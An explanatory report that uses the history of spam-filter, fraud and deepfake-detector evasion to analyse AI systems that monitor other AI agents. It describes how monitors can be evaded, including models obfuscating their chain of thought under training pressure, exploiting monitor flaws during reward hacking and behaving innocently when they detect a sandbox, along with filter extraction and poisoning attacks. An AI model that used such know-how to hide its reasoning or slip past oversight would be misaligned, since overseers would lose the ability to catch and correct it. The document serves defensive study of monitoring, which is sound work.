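# What the evasion of spam, fraud and deepfake detectors implies for AI systems that monitor other AI systems

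## How detectors work and how they come to be evaded

A detector scores an item, such as an email, a card payment, a video or a page of text, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The score estimates how likely the item is to be spam, fraud, a deepfake or machine-written text. Email providers and banks have used detectors for decades against people who make a living by evading them.

AI developers now use detectors, called monitors, on their own products. A monitor checks the behaviour of an AI system and is usually an AI system itself. Developers use monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, will behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. AI monitors have become the main form of oversight for the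 agents that developers run inside their own companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). In a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI employee reported that monitoring covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

Much therefore depends on how well a detector keeps working when what it monitors changes in response. Spam filters, fraud scores and deepfake detectors have faced this problem for years. What can builders of AI monitors learn from the results, and where does the comparison fail?

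### Scores, thresholds and errors

For every detector, someone has to choose the cut-off that determines which scores are flagged. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used one monitor that gave scores from 0 to 1 and another that gave scores from 0 to 10. They set each cut-off so that the monitor would flag 5% of the harmless examples in a validation set. Wherever the cut-off is set, a detector will flag some harmless cases, miss some harmful ones, or both.

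Suppose a detector scores 1,000 messages, of which 100 are bad. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Bad, flagged | Bad, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 180 | 720 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 |
| High | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad items that the detector flags, which is 90% at the middle threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, which is 90 out of 135, or two thirds. Raising the threshold increases precision to 89% and cuts the false positive rate to 1%, but the detector then misses 30 bad messages instead of 10. Lowering it catches 98 of the 100 bad messages but also flags 180 harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error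 but increases the other, so the builder needs a better score to reduce both.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are bad, which is 10% in this example. If bad items become rarer, precision falls even though the detector is no worse. This is a serious problem when detecting something as rare as fraud.

Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the false positive rate its owner can tolerate. Joining the three settings in the table with straight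 lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97, but the same detector misses 30% of bad messages at a 1% false positive rate.

All of these figures describe a detector's performance on a particular collection of items, which an opponent can change. Evasion means changing a bad item so that the detector no longer flags it but it still serves its purpose. In the table, evasion moves messages from the first column of counts to the second. The counts in the two harmless columns hardly change, because most ordinary senders have no reason to adapt, so a defender who monitors only false alarms will not notice the evasion. Lowering the threshold may catch some of the missed items, but it also raises more false alarms, as described above.

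Even without a live opponent, a detector's measured miss rate depends heavily on the source of the bad examples. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested a single monitor on fabricated records of AI agents causing harm. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful attacks, depending on the method that produced them. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of examples is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would perform against a determined opponent. An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the detector and adjusts to it, comes closer to measuring that.

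### What an AI monitor reads and what it can do

A spam filter works from the message and some facts about its sender. An AI monitor can use more information than that, because the developer owns the system it monitors.

The most obvious evidence is the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes action-only monitoring as a minimum that works where a harmful action is plainly incriminating but is not enough by itself.

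The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, has been rated the most informative signal at present. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text should reveal anything. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. To do more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard enough tasks, the text therefore serves as working memory, and some of the real reasoning has to pass through it. On easier tasks, a model may reason in writing only out of habit, which could change. Developers also tend to reward only the final answer, so the reasoning may contain what training discourages in the answer. For example, models about to cheat have written "Let's hack"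 in their reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues point out gaps in this argument. Some reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part doesn't have to, and some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

A third kind of evidence is the model's internal numerical state. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads this state instead of the model's text. Taylor and colleagues found that simple probes were starting to enter production, while more elaborate ways of reading a model's internals were still experimental. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the same work, adds another kind of evidence, the messages that AI systems send one another. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can catch an AI system's misbehaviour from all these kinds of evidence.

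Once a monitor flags something, it can block the action, alert a person or log the event. A gentler option than blocking is for the surrounding software to undo the step, or discard it and have the agent produce another. Alerts take longer. OpenAI's coding monitor sent its more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, which is slow compared with an agent that runs several commands a minute. A log doesn't stop the action, but investigators may need it later.

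The detection threshold should depend on what happens after a flag, because that determines how much trouble a false alarm causes. As Korbak and colleagues note, a monitor with a high false positive rate can still be useful if the only consequence of a flag is that the model tries again. The same threshold would be impractical if an analyst had to spend an hour on every flag. Developers can combine automated responses with human review by arranging monitors in stages. The system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally a human response.

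### Three forms of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is any process, human or automatic, that keeps whatever the detector does not flag, whether or not anyone intends to evade detection. It comes in three forms, which differ considerably in speed and strength.

The oldest way to evade a detector is trial and error by a person. Someone sends a message or uploads a file, sees whether it got through, changes something and tries again. With malware, this has gone on for decades. Security analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a program can do no damage, and watch what happens. Malware authors responded with programs that check for signs of a sandbox and behave innocently when they find them. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026), which applies the history of malware analysis to the testing of AI agents, describes how analysts made their sandboxes more realistic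 while attackers kept the same basic idea and got better at telling sandboxes from real machines. The paper calls the balance "perpetually contested" and warns that better monitoring of AI agents may likewise push them from obvious violations towards deniable ones. That warning is a conjecture from analogy, but a reasonable one for agents that can learn from experience to tell when someone is watching.

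Training a generator directly against a detector is faster than changing outputs by hand. The generator, such as a text or image model, repeatedly produces outputs for the detector to score, and the training procedure adjusts the generator's parameters to make outputs with better scores more likely. If the procedure has access to the detector's internals, it can calculate which small changes would improve the score. Without that access, it can still use the detector's verdict as a reward or penalty. In the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, a small language model wrote 256 answers per training step for 400 steps, or roughly 100,000 attempts per run.

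A model trained on this scale learns whatever patterns a detector's errors have. Wong and colleagues found that their model learned to exploit systematic flaws in accurate monitors. Simulated monitors with purely random errors, which offer no pattern to learn, did at least as well with equal or lower accuracy. If the monitor reads the model's chain of thought, training against it can produce obfuscation, in which the model still misbehaves but its reasoning text no longer reveals it.

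The remaining form is selection by developers. When a monitor raises alarms about a model, the team repairs the training environment, changes the data or starts from an earlier version, and keeps the version that no longer raises alarms. This is often good engineering. *CoT Monitoring* reports that watching a frontier agent's reasoning in real time during training revealed bugs and loopholes that developers could patch. But the alarms can also stop because the model now misbehaves in a way the monitor cannot detect, and the team keeps that version too. Korbak and colleagues write of "evolutionary pressure" on the chain of thought across successive training runs.

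A model's written reasoning can become a poorer guide to how it reaches its decisions even if no developer wants a deceptive model and the model has no wish to deceive. Developers may not even have the monitor in mind. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might train a model to keep its reasoning short or leave out offensive content, or might show the reasoning to customers and then find commercial or legal grounds for making it look safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor models through their reasoning.

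*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses an example to argue that selecting models with a detector damages it less than training models against it. In the example, 10 of 100 candidate models are aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the others, but a tiny adjustment could make any failing model pass without changing its conduct. If developers train every model until it passes, they probably just teach the misaligned ones to pass, and a passing model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test. If they instead discard each failure and start afresh with a new idea, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The test stays useful because no model was trained to pass it.

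In practice, developers use the last attempt's score to choose the next one, rather than drawing new models at random as in the example, which brings the process somewhat closer to direct training. Their ideas may also succeed or fail together, in which case a new attempt adds little. Testing helps much less when aligned models are rare or the test is poor. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions the sharp line between the two uses because ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, but it agrees that some signals are better held in reserve. The distinction still holds, but as a matter of degree. Selecting among a handful of versions puts far less pressure on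 a monitor than 100,000 scored attempts do, and the pressure grows as a team tries more versions and relies more on the alarms to choose the next one.

### Four things to watch

Whether a detector keeps working depends less on its accuracy at release than on the contest between detection and evasion that follows. Four features of that contest matter in every case, and the first is who or what adapts. Spammers adapt to a spam filter, but an AI monitor may face adaptation by an outsider who manipulates the agent, by the agent itself in the middle of a task, by the training procedure or by the developer. A defence against one of these may not work against another.

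The next factor is how much feedback the adapting party gets. If the detector only logs, the party sees nothing. A blocked action reveals a single verdict, a published score reveals more, and a copy of the detector reveals everything. Detector leakage occurs when a detector's scores, code, rules or verdicts reach those it is meant to catch. Any detector that acts on its verdicts leaks some information, because a block that prevents harm also informs whoever attempted it. A deployed model with fixed parameters and no memory between sessions cannot carry that information into its next task. Taylor and colleagues expect that future systems may keep learning between sessions, and those systems could carry it over.

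Evaders also make fewer attempts when they lose more from each failure. A spammer loses almost nothing when an email is rejected, while a fraudster may lose an account that took months to build. In training, a failed attempt only slightly lowers the model's reward, and the next attempt follows at once. An agent caught committing sabotage might face an investigation and retraining, but this deters it only if it takes such consequences into account.

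Finally, detectors are safest relying on evidence that an evader cannot easily change because the attack depends on it. A spammer can reword a message at will but must give the victim some way to respond. An AI agent can describe a deletion as routine maintenance, but it still has to delete the files. A model's chain of thought is evidence of this kind only when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, and fewer tasks meet that condition as models learn to do more of their reasoning internally.

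## Email spam filters

In 1978 a computer manufacturer announced a new machine to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) lists this as the first reported case of digital spam. Spam made up about 10% of all email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, according to *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007). By then only a small fraction of it reached inboxes, although spammers kept finding ways around the filters.

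### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that compares how often each word occurs in known spam and in known harmless mail. If a word is ten times as common in spam, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by ten. Filters add logarithms instead of multiplying, so each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in harmless mail. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give the sum in this form:

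log [P(spam | message) / P(harmless | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | harmless)]

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The first term on the right depends only on the base rate, and the Σ term adds up the weights of the words in the message. The filter flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Filter owners set that threshold high. Fawcett (2003) points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a missed spam message causes slight irritation, but losing a legitimate message can be critical. One early filter flagged a message only if the estimated probability of spam reached 99.9%, which is odds of 999 to 1, or natural log odds of 6.9.

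Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that the first term is zero. The frequencies below are invented.

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of harmless mail with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.1% | +4.4 |
| free | 20% | 2% | +2.3 |
| discount | 10% | 1% | +2.3 |
| order | 12% | 4% | +1.1 |
| meeting | 0.5% | 5% | −2.3 |
| regards | 4% | 20% | −1.6 |

A message with the first four words scores 10.1, and the filter flags it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 7.8, and adding "regards" as well lowers it to 6.2, which lets the message through. A score of 6.2 still corresponds to a 99.8% chance of spam, but the owner set the cut-off higher than that to protect harmless mail. Four more words with the same weight as "meeting" would lower the score to about −3, or a chance of spam below 5%.

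Spammers can pad an email with innocent words without changing the offer or the link. The extra words cost almost nothing to send, and spammers format them so that readers barely notice. Naive Bayes is called naive because it treats every word as independent evidence. A person would see that "meeting" has nothing to do with an offer of cheap pills, but the filter still subtracts the word's full weight from the spam score.

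### Moves and countermoves at Hotmail

Microsoft trained its first spam filters on email that 20 users had collected from their own inboxes and labelled, and then went many months without updating them. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam for a long time. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add. Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, then began asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. It also adopted learning methods that could let through half as much spam as naive Bayes.

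Spammers next attacked the step before scoring, in which the filter splits a message into words. Some replaced a letter in a word such as "free" with its numerical HTML code. The recipient still saw the normal word, but the filter processed the raw text and did not find "free" in it. Goodman and colleagues found this trick in 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003, but in 0% by 2004.

The trick died out so fast because legitimate senders almost never encode an ordinary letter this way. Once filters looked for the encoding, it became strong evidence of spam, probably better evidence than the word it concealed. Fawcett describes filters that removed stray punctuation and bogus HTML tags to recover the word, then also counted them as evidence of spam. A disguise only helps if legitimate mail has the same features. Spammers could also break up words with invisible comments or other tags in many different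 ways, some of them hard to detect, and this technique grew from 7% of Hotmail's spam to 15% over the same period.

Spammers and filter developers then turned to other parts of the message. Some filters compared new mail with copies of known spam, so spammers made each copy slightly different. Other spammers put the sales text into a picture and surrounded the picture with harmless words. When providers blocked pictures that loaded from the web, spammers embedded them in the message instead. Filters then began to match the embedded pictures, and spammers varied them at random or cut them into pieces for the recipient's email program to reassemble.

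Many researchers concluded that spammers had too many ways to disguise content and turned to the sender's IP address, which identifies the sending machine. Most of the shared blacklists of bad addresses were updated only once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages before their addresses were blocked. Others rented botnets, networks of infected computers that usually belonged to ordinary consumers. One operator charged $3 per computer per month, which was cheap but, unlike adding words to a message, not free.

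Hotmail's experience also shows why a test on old data can mislead. Some filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of historical email, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Filters also did much better when trained on recent spam than on email only a few weeks old. Goodman and colleagues could not tell whether spam was getting harder to detect or whether spammers were just rotating through their techniques.

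### A filter that expects the spammer's next change

To study whether a filter could prepare for evasion in advance, Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, and a delivered message has a fixed value. The spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth. In the experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added or replaced word cost one, so the spammer could change up to 20 words.

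An ordinary filter estimates how often a message like the one in front of it occurs in spam. The improved filter first works out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and then adds up their probabilities:

P(received message | spam) = Σ P(original message | spam), over every original that the spammer would turn into the received message

The sum includes the received message itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message that falls just below the old threshold and contains exactly the harmless words that are easiest for a spammer to add therefore becomes suspicious. By the same reasoning, a message that the old filter would have flagged probably isn't spam if a spammer could easily have disguised it.

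One of the two test collections had 481 spam messages and 2,412 harmless ones. These were the errors when the researchers treated a false alarm as ten times as costly as a miss:

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: false alarms | Improved filter: spam missed | Improved filter: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
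| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam messages got all of them past the ordinary filter, but the improved filter caught as much spam as the ordinary one had before the attack. The improved filter did less well when words were replaced with synonyms, probably because replacing a word removes evidence of spam that adding words leaves in place.

These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, and that the spammer believes the filter is an ordinary one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reconstruct a filter from how it classifies messages.

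Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with both sides adjusting each time, and it never settled. The spammer added the words that the filter weighted as most harmless, and the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then switched to other words, the next round of training made the first set look harmless again, and the spammer went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, although the improved filter beat the ordinary one in every round. This supports the idea that spammers could keep getting spam through by rotating old tricks, at least against a filter that learns only from the latest round.

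### Corrupting the training data

Frequent retraining gives an attacker another opportunity, because the filter learns from mail the attacker sends. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested this on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. They assumed that the attacker could control the body of an email but not its headers, the technical lines that record details such as its route. They also assumed that the victim would correctly label every attack email as spam.

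The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Training SpamBayes on them as spam raised the spam scores of those words and of legitimate messages that contained them. Attack emails built from a list of 90,000 common words from online discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training messages. But the emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training data. The attacker aims to make the filter so annoying that its owner turns it off, which lets all spam through.

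A narrower version of the attack blocks a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that bid. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first measured how much each new message harmed a small test filter and rejected the harmful ones before training. In a preliminary test, it caught every email stuffed with dictionary words without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack, because that attack affects only how the filter classifies a message that has not arrived yet. The second defence recalculated the filter's thresholds after each round of training. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam category, but the filter classed almost all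 spam as "unsure", which leaves the user to sort it by hand.

### Why spam became manageable

Spammers can still disguise their messages, but spam became manageable because email providers began relying less on the message itself and because spamming has thin profit margins.

One major change was sender authentication, which lets the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names, such as a company's web address. The SPF standard does this with a public list of servers that may send mail for the domain, and DKIM uses a cryptographic signature. DMARC connects these checks to the address the recipient sees and lets the domain's owner specify what should happen to mail that fails.

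Authentication makes it harder for a spammer to impersonate a trusted sender, so each domain builds up its own reputation, but it does not identify spam. When an early standard, SenderID, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and authenticating them properly. Gmail now requires authentication from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal accounts. Google tells these senders in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. It began stricter enforcement, including outright rejection, in November 2025. A spammer can reword a message in seconds, but people who don't want it will still report it.

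Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Tougher rules for bulk senders cut these messages by a further 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. These figures count unauthenticated mail, not spam, and some of the reduction probably came from legitimate senders fixing their settings.

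An experiment with SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, shows how much a filter can gain from information outside the text. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) ran more than 2,000 spam messages through it. The filter flagged 62% of them with their original headers but only 9% when the researchers removed most of the headers. The researchers then had a language model rewrite messages that the filter had caught. The rewritten versions got through 9.4% of the time with the original headers and 73.7% of the time with most of them removed, while swapping suspicious words for milder ones almost never worked. The spam was nearly 20 years old, the filter ran on its default settings and the 73.7% rests on only 137 messages, so the difference between results with and without most headers matters more than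 the exact percentages.

Spammers are also vulnerable because they have to send so many messages. A campaign aimed at millions of people reaches some of them early, and their reports can help the filter catch the remaining copies. Large providers can combine information from hundreds of millions of users and update their filters quickly. By 2007, Hotmail could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour. Speed still matters, because 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, according to Google's *Workspace security whitepaper*.

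Spam is also limited by how little each email earns. In 2008, researchers observed a botnet from the inside as it sent nearly 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every 12 million sent. At that rate, even a tiny extra cost per email can wipe out the profit. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion.

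Spammers also relied on a small number of banks to collect their money. Researchers who bought goods advertised in spam found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of them. A spammer could replace a web domain for about a dollar, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. The parent company of one of the banks confirmed that it had stopped working with the customer involved. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam doesn't sell anything. Still, global email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer went offline in 2009, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2012).

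### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Spam made up 45% of global email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). *The Underground Economy of Spam* (2011) cites an estimate by Symantec, another security company, that the share was more than 89% in 2010. The two companies see different mail, so the size of the fall is approximate.

Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day, and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information. If the rate is exactly 99.9%, about 14 million unwanted messages still reach Gmail users every day. The true number could be higher, because Google can count only the misses it learns about.

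By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of spam, according to *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). Researchers at two American universities and the email security company Barracuda estimated this using detectors of AI-written text calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT. For business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, the figure was about 14%. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Attackers also appeared to be testing which wordings got past defences and attracted more clicks.

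The researchers studied emails that Barracuda had already detected, so they could not measure how much AI-written spam escaped. Their data do show that Barracuda caught a great deal of well-written spam. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that one of the researchers, Asaf Cidon, did not consider the 51% figure worrying as long as AI-generated spam remained text.

Cost may explain why AI has changed ordinary spam so little. Josten and Weis paid 0.17 cents to rewrite an email. If a spammer rewrote every copy separately and still needed 12 million emails to make a sale, the rewriting would cost about $21,000 per sale, or $210 at a hundredth of the price. It makes more sense for the spammer to produce a few versions and send each to thousands of people, which leaves the filter with many copies to match.

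Personalised phishing has changed more, because a better message can earn far more per recipient. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) found that emails tailored by a language model got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and that generic emails did no better when AI wrote them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that fully automated personalised emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts. It estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Filters also can't match a message written for one person to earlier copies or use reports from other recipients.

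The same work tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, as a detector. It classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. The emails were a fixed set and were not adapted to evade the model. The set was also too small to show whether the false positive rate is low enough for email. Even if all 381 emails had been harmless, zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. According to Ferrara, Cisco advertises a rate below one in a million for its email filter.

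Attackers have also found ways around sender reputation. Kaspersky found spammers abusing OpenAI's team-invitation feature to send spam from real OpenAI addresses. SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*, which reports Barracuda's 2026 data, describes attackers who take over someone's account and write to that person's contacts. Such messages can pass authentication and benefit from another sender's good reputation. They are also more persuasive. In a 2006 Indiana University experiment, 16% of people gave their login details to an unknown sender and 72% to an apparent friend.

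### What carries over to AI monitors

Signals in the text of spam sometimes stayed useful for only a week, because spammers could change the text for free. A sender's reputation has remained useful for two decades because an attacker must build, rent or steal one. Likewise, a record of an AI agent's actions is harder to fake than the agent's own description of them, provided that a separate system keeps the record and the agent cannot edit it. But spammers also have to make a profit, which limits their attempts. A model that training pushes to evade a monitor has no such limit, because the developer pays for every attempt.

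Email providers can also let through millions of spam messages every day without making email useless, because most of them do little harm. The recipient usually recognises a missed message and can report it with one click, which gives the provider a new example for training the filter. When an AI monitor misses sabotage, the damage may be much greater, and there may be no recipient to notice the sabotage. The monitor's developers then have no missed example to learn from unless they find one by investigating or create one in a test.

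## Detectors whose scores or code leaked: Proofpoint and Apple's NeuralHash

A spammer who can check which test emails arrive learns a little about the filter from each one. In 2005 Lowd and Meek worked out how much an outsider can learn from such pass-or-block results alone. The email security company Proofpoint later exposed its filter's scores, and Apple put an entire image-matching model on its customers' devices.

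### How far yes-or-no answers go

Lowd and Meek studied linear detectors, the family to which naive Bayes filters belong. Such a detector flags an item x if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold T:

flag x if Σ wᵢxᵢ > T

The outsider starts from an ideal item x*, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The outsider only needs to find an item that passes and whose cost is little more than the minimum needed to pass, and doesn't need to reconstruct the detector.

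If the features can take any value, the outsider can find a passing item whose total change is within any chosen margin, say 1%, of the smallest that would work. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, far more slowly than if the outsider tried every combination. If each feature is either present or absent, like a word, and all changes count equally, the outsider can find a passing item with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Both results assume that the detector stays the same and that the outsider knows what the features are, can submit any item and see the verdict, and already has one flagged item and one that passes.

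With continuous features, the disguise that takes the least effort changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of effort. To find that feature, the outsider needs to compare the weights. Yes-or-no answers are enough for this because each well-chosen query halves the range in which a value can lie, so twenty answers narrow it to about a millionth of its original size.

This halving doesn't work for words. Working out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the outsider doesn't need to know which words matter. They can start from a message that passes and move it closer to the ideal one by cancelling a change, or replacing two changes with one, whenever the result still passes. When neither step is possible any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If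 a passing message existed with fewer than half as many, at least one of its changes would lower the score more than two of the current changes combined, so the outsider could still replace those two with it.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. One set its weights with naive Bayes and the other with maximum entropy.

| Filter | Words the attacker could change | Median changes needed | Median queries |
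|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the disguised messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not start because swapping words in the body did not change the verdict. A spammer who sends millions of emails can easily send 25,000 more.

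Some detectors are much harder to search. If a rule passes only two particular items, an outsider who has one can find the other only by luck or by trying everything. Lowd and Meek also left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter would stay useful if the filter's owner retrained it often. Proofpoint's defence of its product later depended partly on that question.

### Proofpoint's scores

Proofpoint's Email Protection product wrote details of its spam scoring into the headers of the emails it processed, so that customers could see the results in their other systems. If a customer's own mail server returned an email because the address did not exist, the returned copy could include those headers and reveal the score to the sender.

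Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for training a copy of Proofpoint's model on scored emails. They had presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official US record of the vulnerability, an attacker could use the copy to learn how to write emails that received better scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers used the copy to get malicious emails past the live system.

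An outsider can learn much more from a filter's scores than from its verdicts. In a linear filter, if two messages differ by one word, the difference between their scores is that word's weight. Finding that weight from verdicts would take a series of queries. A score also shows whether a change helped when the message is still far above the threshold and the verdict would be "spam" both before and after. The outsider doesn't have to choose the messages carefully, because a large amount of ordinary scored mail is enough to train a copy of the filter.

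Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem's severity at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint said the exposed number was an interim score that its product did not use directly to block spam. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached their servers, and said they could also remove the score header without making the product less effective.

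The newer engine is the strongest part of Proofpoint's answer, since a copy built from one set of mailboxes may not describe how the engine treats another. The five-minute updates are harder to judge, because new rules aimed at the latest spam campaigns might leave most of the older model's word weights unchanged, and Proofpoint gave no figure for how quickly a copy would go out of date. An interim score can still help an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final one. Proofpoint's advice on the header also means the company had been exposing the score without any benefit to detection.

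### NeuralHash on users' devices

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known child sexual abuse material in photos that users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The system relied on NeuralHash, which uses a neural network to reduce an image to a string of 96 bits called a hash. Resizing or compressing an image should leave its hash unchanged, while different images should have different hashes. NeuralHash only helps to determine whether an image is a copy of one already in a database, not what the image shows.

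Apple's security review of the system (2021) described the process. The user's device would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted database and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple's servers could decrypt the results only after an account passed a threshold, initially set at 30 matches. The servers would then check the matching images with a second, independent hash, and human reviewers would look at low-resolution versions before Apple reported anyone.

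Unlike Proofpoint, Apple hid the verdicts. The device could not determine whether a photo had matched or how many matches an account had. But Apple gave every user the model, and it put the matching code on the device partly so that outside researchers could verify that the code searched only for images in the database.

On 18 August 2021 a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had found a version of NeuralHash in an existing release of the iPhone's software and rebuilt it. Another user soon produced a collision, a pair of unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple also pointed to the 30-match threshold, the secret second check and the human reviewers. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the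 final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought attackers could do little more with collisions than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images.

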